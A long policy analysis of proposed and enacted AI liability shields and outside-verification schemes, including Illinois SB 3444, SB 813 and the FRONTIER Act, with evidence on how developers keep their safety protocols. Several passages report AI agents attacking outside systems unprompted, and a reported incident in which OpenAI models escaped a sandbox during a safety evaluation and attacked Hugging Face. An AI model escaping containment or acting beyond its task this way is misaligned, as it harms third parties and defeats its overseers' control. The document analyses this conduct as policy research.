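A strong protocol can leave a developer worse off under SB 3444. Suppose the protocol required two managers to sign the report on biological risks before release, and only one did. The lapse had nothing to do with the hacking, but the bill requires the developer to have "adhered to" its protocol and makes no allowance for minor or irrelevant breaches. On a literal reading, the developer loses its immunity because of the missing signature. It then faces an ordinary negligence suit, which it might well win because its protocol is so thorough. It would also argue that it had substantially complied, which a court might accept.

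Still, this risk gives developers a reason to promise less. If each specific commitment has an independent 1% chance of being broken before release, a developer with 5 commitments has a 95% chance of keeping them all, while one with 50 has only about a 60% chance. Under SB 1047, a missing signature would hardly matter, because the court would consider "the extent to which" the developer had followed its protocol.

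Finally, suppose that a model has crossed the threshold at which its developer's protocol requires extra safeguards against hacking. A week before release, the developer raises the threshold and publishes the new version of the protocol. SB 3444 requires no notice of changes and no copies of earlier versions. The developer would argue that it followed the old protocol until the change and the new one afterwards. The victims' best argument would be that the developer was reckless, since raising a threshold because a model has crossed it looks like ignoring a known risk. But they would need internal records showing why the developer made the change.

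SB 1047 would not have banned the change outright, but it would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have had to keep dated copies and publish the new version within 30 days, in this case up to 23 days after release. That is too late to warn anyone before the release, but a court could have compared the two versions.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation found in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years.

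### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a 2025 federal bill, would make immunity depend on disclosure for developers of AI tools used by professionals such as doctors, lawyers and financial advisers. PYMNTS reported that the developer would have to publish its model's specifications, while the professional would remain legally responsible for exercising due diligence and verifying the system's output. Lummis denied that this amounted to "blanket immunity". The bill would not protect developers that were reckless or engaged in wilful misconduct, and would not cover self-driving vehicles.

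This design has a clearer rationale than SB 3444 because a trained professional can check the model's output before it harms anyone. A doctor who knows a model's limits, for example, can check a suggested dose, and the patient can sue a doctor who fails to do so. That reasoning is weaker when the professional has no practical way to spot the error. It doesn't apply to an agent that attacks strangers' computers, so the developer in the $2 billion example would get no protection from the RISE Act.

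If the harm were instead a wrong dose, the quality of the developer's safety protocol would probably make little difference. A developer with a weak protocol could qualify for immunity by making the required disclosures about a danger, even if it had not reduced that danger. It would keep its immunity if it breached the protocol in a way unrelated to the error, or if it loosened the protocol late, unless the loosening made the disclosures misleading or amounted to recklessness.

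### OpenAI and Anthropic on SB 3444

OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on the Illinois shield. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported in April that OpenAI was backing SB 3444. The company said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use them, and that it hoped state laws would inform a national framework. These reasons support published protocols and consistent rules, but they don't explain why a developer that was careless, but not reckless, should owe nothing to the victims of a catastrophe.

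Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and would create an incident reporting system. SB 3261 would also make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Both companies therefore supported published safety plans but disagreed about whether publishing one should protect a developer from lawsuits.

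Two law professors whom Munis interviewed sided with Anthropic on this point. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law usually disregards a company's state of mind when its activity is highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Gabriel Weil, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it offered near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement. The bill's text supports Weil's criticism, because a developer could satisfy the publication conditions with a general summary of whatever it already does.

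Illinois legislators did not include a shield of this kind in SB 315, the frontier AI law that the state enacted that July.

### The general case for shields

Supporters of shields argue that developers need to know in advance what the law expects of them. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful their developers must be. Responsibility could fall on the company that built the model or the business that deployed it. This uncertainty might lead a developer to delay a useful model or spend money on legal defence instead of safety. Lummis's office argued similarly for the RISE Act, saying that outdated liability rules expose developers to unbounded legal risk and discourage innovation.

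SB 3444 would provide this certainty only for catastrophes. Claims for smaller harms, which are likely to be far more common, would remain as unpredictable as before. For a small developer, immunity from a ruinous judgment might still be decisive. But a company worth $100 billion could pay for a $2 billion disaster fifty times over, so the shield would take effect long before the company became unable to compensate its victims.

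The other main argument for these shields is that, in principle, companies will be more open about their practices if they don't fear being sued over what they reveal. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that governments can offer in exchange for outside audits and disclosure.

SB 3444 would do little to remove that fear. Victims would still search internal records for signs of recklessness, so a developer would still have a reason not to write down its worries. The public would receive redacted summaries. A month before Cunningham filed the bill, California had already made large developers publish their frameworks without offering them any immunity. Where a law already requires disclosure, a shield has to provide some further benefit to justify what victims lose. A legislature might reasonably reduce liability in exchange for audits or access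 to unreleased models, but SB 3444 makes both optional.

### The general case against them

Critics of shields point out how little is known about preventing AI disasters. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) responded to a working group advising California on frontier AI policy. In the comments on liability, Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold called safe harbours that limit ordinary tort liability "a risky bet" while the size of the risks is uncertain and robust mitigations have yet to be found. They consider liability well suited to such uncertainty. To write a good safe harbour, a legislature must know beforehand which precautions are enough. Under ordinary liability, a developer that discovers a new danger has a reason to act on it at once, even if no statute mentions it.

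This objection would weaken if researchers agreed on a set of precautions that worked. It is strongest against immunity and much weaker against SB 1047's list of considerations, which would have let a court consider new knowledge.

ARI goes further in its 2026 proposals, which call for government to set mandatory standards because companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. ARI also argues that complying with those standards should not create immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. This gives developers a reason to do more than the standards require, but it prevents lawmakers from motivating judgment-proof developers by offering immunity in exchange for verified care.

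Shields are also hard to reconcile with the Trump administration's reliance on lawsuits to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). If lawsuits are meant to replace new safety rules, a shield against the largest claims removes developers' main incentive to prevent the worst harms.

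### Proposals to widen liability

Some 2026 proposals would move the law in the opposite direction. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a core dispute over whether companies should be strictly liable for harm caused by their agents or liable only when they failed to take reasonable precautions.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, regardless of the precautions they took. The advocacy group published the model bill in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. The bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Its thresholds, which include 100 deaths and more than $1 billion of property damage, are close to those in SB 3444, but the Illinois bill would remove liability rather than extend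 it. Under the model bill, the developer in the $2 billion example would owe the victims whether its protocol was weak, strong or recently loosened, so a good protocol would save it money only by preventing disasters.

If several developers contributed to a model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. The developers could then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm, but having been more careful would not reduce a developer's share. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes from the use of that model or models derived from it. Developers could not use contracts to pass these costs to their customers.

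In its summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) mainly argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see", because a few companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety choices. This is a serious problem for negligence claims and a worse one under SB 3444, where victims might have to show what managers knew. Courts can order companies to hand over documents, but this helps only if the companies created them.

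The model bill doesn't require insurance, so a developer that could not pay for all the damage from a disaster might still find it cheaper to skip precautions. The bill preserves negligence claims, so a careful developer could still benefit from its protocol when contesting punitive damages under existing law. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would apply product liability to AI models and lists factors for judging whether a model is defective. Safety features would matter to that judgment as part of the product's design.

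In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. If so, a developer could not defeat a claim by showing that it had followed a good protocol.

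Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill under which a developer's precautions would still affect its liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Stanciuc describes the bill as imposing liability on developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The difference matters because a developer with a mediocre protocol could easily fail a test of reasonableness but would have a good chance of showing that it had not been reckless. At the Senate hearing that Roll Call covered, the law professor Paul Ohm argued that existing tort law could adapt to AI agents and urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

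Strict liability would make any future shield more valuable to developers. In the worked example, immunity for verified care would save a careful developer 19 under strict liability, but nothing under a negligence rule that courts applied perfectly. If Congress passed something like the CLAIM Act, developers would therefore have far more reason to seek an exemption, and legislators could demand much more than a published summary in return.

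## Liability shields based on outside verification or an approved code

SB 3444 would grant a developer immunity for a protocol that nobody else had judged. Other designs rely on an outsider, either a private verifier that inspects the developer or a public body that approves a common standard. In the worked example, immunity for verified care kept a solvent developer careful as long as the checks caught more than a quarter of false claims of care. The outsider therefore has to be competent and independent, and lawmakers have to decide what a developer gains by passing.

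### Ball's licensed certifiers

The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that a government commission license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Certification would be voluntary. A certified developer would undergo a yearly audit, and in exchange nobody could sue it in tort over harm from other people's misuse of its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier withdrew its certificate.

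A certified developer would still be liable for workplace injuries and other ordinary corporate torts, for breaches of statutes such as consumer protection and civil rights law, and for harm from its own use of a model. Ball's example of such harm is a model that escapes from the developer's internal systems and harms outsiders, which resembles what California alleges about the attack on Hugging Face.

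Ball's proposal and SB 3444 cover almost opposite cases. If a criminal group uses a model to build malware, the developer would be protected under Ball's proposal but probably not under SB 3444. If an agent given a routine task attacks other companies on its own, SB 3444 would apply, but Ball's safe harbour probably would not, because the customer did not misuse the agent.

Ball defends the safe harbour by comparing AI to electricity and telephones. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and lawmakers deal with such harms through regulation instead. Negligence law covers only foreseeable harm, but Ball argues that this limit would exclude almost nothing for a technology that can assist with any human activity. Ball also objects that juries with no expertise would set the first safety standards, in whatever order cases happened to reach them.

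The comparison with telephones is imperfect because a phone company can do little about what its customers say. Ball, however, lists monitoring for illicit requests and making models resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) among the tasks that fall mainly to AI developers. Ball would have the certifiers enforce such precautions before any harm occurs.

Ball also points out that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme. But that programme compensates people who cannot easily sue, and Ball's proposal has no equivalent fund. The property owners in the malware example could recover money from a certified developer only if they showed gross negligence or worse.

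Ball suggests two weaker variants. One would limit the full safe harbour to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. For larger incidents, the developer would get either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. This avoids the perverse result under SB 3444, where a developer can owe less for causing more damage. However, Ball notes that someone would have to estimate the damage before any trial.

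The second variant would replace the safe harbour with a rebuttable presumption for every claim. Ball expects some developers would then decline to join. That seems likely, since they would pay for audits in return for a small advantage in court.

### What became of California's SB 813

California came close to testing a stronger version of this idea with SB 813. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers. A developer could have defeated any claim for injury or property damage by showing that its model was certified at the time, unless its misconduct was intentional. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

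This defence went well beyond Ball's proposal. It applied to harms beyond misuse, covered gross negligence and recklessness, and also protected businesses that deployed a certified model. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee added that such a company would have a reason not to look for dangers, since ignorance would help it show that it had not caused harm intentionally.

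The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the defence was unnecessary. It said that companies could already cite compliance with good standards as evidence of care, and that victims should not lose their claims because a certifier's standards were poor. Technology trade groups opposed the bill for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague, and TechNet worried that industry would have too little say in the standards.

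Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care that protected only developers. Victims could overcome it with admissible evidence to the contrary. The presumption was still in the bill in May, as the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows, but the January summary of the bill's provisions in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) does not mention it. By July the bill instead proposed a state commission that would publish voluntary standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

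Governor Newsom signed an even narrower version on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops the commission and gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which developers don't have to hire. All that remains of the original defence is a sentence saying that, in lawsuits over harm caused by AI, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

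A court would probably have admitted such an audit as evidence anyway. The sentence also refers to performing an audit, not to its result, so a developer that had failed could in theory cite it too, although the victims would make sure the jury heard about the failure. California thus ended up close to the position of the plaintiffs' lawyers. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary and gives January 1 as its start date. CIO Dive reported that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

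### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would require two kinds of outside checks, which would establish quite different things.

The first is a yearly compliance audit, similar to the one Illinois has enacted. It would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety framework, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls. Such an audit can't show that the framework itself is adequate, but the bill partly addresses this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements.

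The second check concerns adequacy. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government. The organisation would assess at least every six months whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The developer would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to any recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that response was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

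The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could meet this test without taking reasonable care. In the worked example, releasing the model without special care causes $40 million of expected harm. If the release were expected to bring $100 million of benefits, it would pass the bill's test, even though spending another $10 million on care would prevent $20 million of harm. A court deciding negligence would focus on the developer's failure to take that precaution.

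The bill makes outside verification a duty, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A favourable assessment would have no stated effect on the developer's liability, as the bill contains no safe harbour, presumption or lower penalty for a developer that passes. In a negligence suit, the assessment would be ordinary evidence, and an unfavourable one could be very damaging to a developer that had ignored its recommendations. The bill exempts assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests, but it doesn't prevent victims from demanding them in a lawsuit.

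Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside auditing or disclosure about catastrophic risk. Most of what the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws require falls in these areas, although a state might argue that a duty already in force is not "new". States could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers, which would preserve ordinary negligence claims. They could probably also pass a liability shield, which imposes no obligation, or a strict liability law, which falls outside these areas.

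The bill was at an early stage when this text was prepared on July 22, 2026, and the spaces for its number and committee were still blank. It followed a discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June, which also provided for licensed verifiers.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. As of September 14, nobody had published its text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue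 for a breach of the duty or whether passing a government test would help a developer defend itself.

### Approved codes and recognised standards

The European Union's AI Act already offers a milder reward. The European Commission can fine companies that break the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, and a company's commitments under an approved code of practice can affect the size of the fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The law firm CMS notes that the Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

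Under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets a fine. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu also requires it to consider commitments made in codes of practice. The article sets no fixed discount, and it refers to commitments "made" without saying whether the company must have kept them. A company that signed the code and then ignored it would still have a poor case for leniency, and the Commission might treat the broken promises as a sign of negligence.

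Even a small reduction in fines could be valuable. A developer with €20 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €600 million, so a 10% reduction would save it up to €60 million. That is many times the largest penalty for a single violation of California's SB 53. Unlike SB 3444's immunity for developers that agree to the European requirements, the reduction would not affect compensation for victims.

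Developers may also rely on the code before any fine arises, to demonstrate that they comply with the act, according to the law firm Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

It is too early to know how much signing the code helps a developer. The Commission gained its power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, and press coverage from that month mentions no fine on a model developer. A quick decision was unlikely because the Commission must send a company its preliminary findings before deciding on a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate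 for the work. If developers doubt that the Commission can investigate them, the prospect of a lower fine gives them little reason to sign the code or follow it.

Texas and Colorado have passed laws that give a defence to companies following recognised risk-management standards, without requiring an outside verifier. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, bans a short list of intentional abuses, such as developing an AI system to incite self-harm. A company can avoid liability under the act if it discovers a violation through internal review and substantially complies with a recognised framework, such as the generative AI framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as originally passed, dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. It gave developers that met its requirements a rebuttable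 presumption of reasonable care, and a defence to those that found and cured a violation while following NIST's framework or a similar one. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026.

In both states, only the attorney general can enforce the act, so these defences don't reduce what a developer owes to the victims of a disaster under ordinary tort law.

| Design | Outside check or standard | Effect on victims' claims | Effect on government penalties |
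|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Voluntary certification | Safe harbour for harm from user misuse | None |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Voluntary certification | Full defence unless misconduct was intentional | None |
| SB 813, as enacted | Voluntary audit | Evidence, but not conclusive | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Compulsory audit and assessment | None stated | None for passing |
| EU Article 101 | Voluntary code | None | Commission considers commitments when setting a fine |
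| Texas act | Recognised framework, with no outside check | None | Defence for violations found by internal review |

### Verifiers that depend on their clients

Under Ball's proposal, SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses its own verifier. SB 813 expressly allows the verifier to accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that verifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards.

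This temptation could be strong, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a verifier earns $1 million by certifying a careless developer, which will go to another, more lenient verifier if refused. The verifier's licence is worth $20 million in future profits, and the government will revoke it if a certified model causes a disaster. The chance of a disaster is 2%, as in the worked example. Issuing the certificate therefore earns the verifier $1 million and costs it an average of $400,000 (2% of $20 million), so it certifies the developer.

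SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result of an assessment. The FRONTIER Act bans them for compliance auditors and lets the Commerce Department set the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers. These bans prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but a developer can still decline to rehire a verifier it found too strict.

Licensing helps more if the government checks the verifiers' work before anything goes wrong. If officials repeated one assessment in ten and revoked the licence of any verifier they caught being lenient, leniency would cost the verifier in the example $2 million on average, twice what the client is worth. The FRONTIER Act would allow this by letting the Commerce Department order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. But repeating an assessment takes expertise, and Ball favours private verifiers partly because government tends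 to know less about frontier AI.

The FRONTIER Act's grounds for revoking a licence also give verifiers a reason to report safety problems. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

Ball relies on pressure from a certifier's other clients to keep it strict. If the government revoked a certifier's licence, every developer that certifier had approved would lose its protection, including those that had done nothing wrong, so careful developers would want to avoid a certifier known to be lax. But the government might hesitate to revoke a licence if there were few certifiers. If two covered the whole industry, for example, revoking one licence could expose half of the leading developers to lawsuits at once. Fathom estimated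 in 2025 that only a handful of organisations had the expertise to become certifiers under SB 813, and industry groups have called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent".

A government could instead assign verifiers at random. The verifier in the example would then gain nothing from leniency, because pleasing one developer would not help it get the next client. None of the designs above does this. Ball would probably object, since his proposal depends on developers choosing between certifiers with different methods. Random assignment also does little when there are only one or two qualified verifiers.

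A less drastic option is to change who pays evaluators. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework suggests government funding or a common pool so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. It would also have evaluators publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report, including any disagreements with it. Outsiders could then notice an evaluator that never found fault with any developer, but a developer that still chose its own evaluator could avoid the harshest ones.

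### When a certified model causes a disaster

A competent and honest verifier will sometimes certify a model that later causes a disaster. In the worked example, even a careful developer's model has a 1% chance of causing one, so a disaster doesn't prove the certificate was wrong. The difficult question is who should bear the loss.

Under the original SB 813, the defence depended on whether the model was certified when the injury occurred, so withdrawing the certificate afterwards would not help people already harmed. A coalition of advocacy groups pointed out that a developer would keep the defence even if the certifier had begun decertification over a breach of the safety guidelines. If decertification took a few weeks longer, victims who could have recovered $2 billion might recover nothing.

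Frequent updates create a similar problem. Ball prefers certification of companies because developers change their models almost weekly, while the amended SB 813 would have certified specific models. A model's certificate soon becomes outdated unless the developer has to renew it after each important change. A company's certificate avoids this, but it may protect a new model the certifier has never examined.

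Lawmakers could make verifiers liable for careless assessments. This would give victims someone else to sue, but a verifier worth $20 million could pay only 1% of the damage from a $2 billion disaster. Few organisations might become verifiers if a single mistake could bankrupt them.

The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach and gives licensed verifiers near-total immunity from claims over catastrophes. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The owners of the $2 billion of property could not sue the verifier even if it had knowingly lied. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly making misrepresentations but sets no fine, so the main sanction is losing the licence.

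This immunity is easier to defend because the developer remains liable. The property owners could still sue the developer, which has more than $5 billion in revenue and is far more likely than its verifier to be able to pay. Ball's proposal would protect the developer, and the certifier's main punishment would be losing its licence, so the owners might be able to sue only the criminals.

Compulsory insurance could make verifier liability more useful. Suppose the verifier in the earlier example had to insure itself for $100 million of damages, at a premium based on the risk. Certifying the careless developer would then cost the verifier $2.4 million on average instead of $400,000, more than the $1 million it earned. But the insurer would have to tell lenient verifiers from strict ones, and the people qualified to do that are mostly the same few experts the verifiers need to hire.

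## Evidence on whether protocol conditions change conduct

As of December 2026, no government has put a liability shield specific to frontier AI into force, so nobody can yet measure the effects of one. California's legislators removed SB 813's liability defence before Governor Newsom signed the bill, Illinois enacted SB 315 without a shield, and the RISE Act's immunity remains a proposal. A few milder provisions are in force. SB 53's good-faith exemption and Texas's defence for companies that follow a recognised framework both took effect in January 2026, and since August the European Commission has been able to consider code commitments when it sets a fine. These provisions affect only companies' liability to governments, and none has been in force for a full year.

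### What a direct test would need

Testing whether a liability shield changes conduct requires data on how developers that could qualify for it, and similar developers that could not, behaved before and after it took effect. There is very little such data for frontier AI, because only about a dozen companies have published safety protocols and the largest sell the same models in every state. If Illinois offered immunity for following a protocol, a developer would probably change its conduct everywhere or nowhere, so researchers could not measure the effect by comparing Illinois with other states.

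Counting disasters would also take far too long. In the worked example, care cuts the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% per release. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 2,300 releases each from careful and careless developers.

Researchers would therefore have to measure precautions instead, such as how long experts spent attacking a model before release, or how often a worrying test result delayed one. Someone other than the developer would have to take these measurements, because a liability shield gives companies a reason to record more work even if they don't do more. Researchers would also have to look for precautions beyond those required by law. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish and follow a protocol, so finding that every developer eligible for a shield had one would not show that the shield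 had any effect.

Without a direct test of whether protocol conditions change conduct, the nearest evidence is how developers wrote and kept their protocols when these had few legal consequences, what changed once SB 53 applied, and how people in other fields responded when the law rewarded them for following a written standard or simply reduced their liability.

### What the protocols commit developers to

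Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the protocols that twelve companies published after promising to write them at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each protocol against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A protocol scored 0% on a criterion if it never mentioned the subject and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises, such as "we will", scored higher than discretionary ones, such as "we may consider". Two researchers initially scored the protocols, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

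The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had published on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
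| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The absolute scores are low partly because of the benchmark, which the researchers call aspirational because nuclear and aviation companies have had decades to develop their practices. The gap between the median and the peer ceiling of 54% is harder to excuse, because every provision counted in that ceiling already appeared in some company's protocol, so rivals cannot easily argue that it was impractical to promise.

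A protocol's wording matters most when a liability shield depends on adherence to it. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and often left unclear who had the final say. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so each could lower its standards once the others had. A developer with such a protocol could satisfy SB 3444's adherence condition while doing very little.

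The scores rate companies' written protocols rather than their conduct. A company with strong private practices but a short protocol would score badly, while one that set its danger thresholds far too high could still score well for having them. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its protocol, which came third.

The study does give one example of how far a developer's conduct can diverge from its documents. xAI had committed in its protocol to share the results of its evaluations, but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. An earlier draft of the protocol contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 omitted. Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds. This resembles the earlier hypothetical in which a developer raises a threshold that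 its model has crossed, although a company is free to revise a draft and the study does not establish why xAI did so.

### Whether companies kept an earlier set of promises

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on subjects such as adversarial testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far 16 signatories had kept them. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text, and gave a company a point only for each indicator that its own publications showed it had satisfied by the end of 2024.

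The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed a year after the first group and only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company scored zero in this study if it did not publish sufficient evidence, so a zero does not mean that it did nothing. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about how they protect their model weights, and some of the signatories barely develop models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, had the six highest scores, which could be because they took greater care or only because they published more reports and blog posts. Wang and colleagues did not measure what companies were doing before they signed, so the scores can't show whether the commitments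 changed anything. They recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did differently.

The study is still useful for judging liability shields because it shows how much outsiders can learn when companies choose what to disclose. For about half of the companies' promises, a careful search of public documents after more than a year could not establish whether they had been kept. Victims who sued would have more power to demand records, but only after the harm had occurred.

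The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was similarly cautious. It found that twelve companies had published or updated frontier safety protocols in 2025, but that most risk management remained voluntary and evidence of how well it worked in practice was limited.

### What changed after SB 53 took effect

SB 53 turned promises of this kind into legal obligations on January 1, 2026. The law imposes a duty rather than offering reduced liability for compliance, but developers' reactions to it still give some idea of how they treat a protocol when they can be penalized for breaking it.

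Anthropic responded in December 2025 by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive. With two documents, a company can put the legal minimum in one and its more ambitious promises in the other, where breaking them may carry less legal risk. Some risk remains, because SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a company could violate that ban by advertising a voluntary policy it was ignoring. A more innocent explanation for the second document is that Anthropic wrote it to cover the ten subjects the statute lists.

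In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported a finding by the Future of Life Institute, which grades leading AI companies twice a year. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. This would be expected if legal penalties made specific promises riskier. But Stelling and colleagues had found some protocols weakening before SB 53 applied, so the law can't be the whole explanation. Competition between developers would produce the same pattern.

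Other commitments grew stronger later in the year. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted a tougher version of the law, which it had previously opposed. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House plan in September that calls for independent audits and "robust internal controls". Both steps followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The timing suggests that a public failure, and the prospect of stricter rules after it, influenced these companies more than SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million did.

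The attack also showed how little developers must report under the law. SB 53 requires them to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, but KQED explained that this requirement did not cover the attack, which began during an internal safety evaluation and caused no death, injury or catastrophe. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that the state said the attack fell below the reporting threshold.

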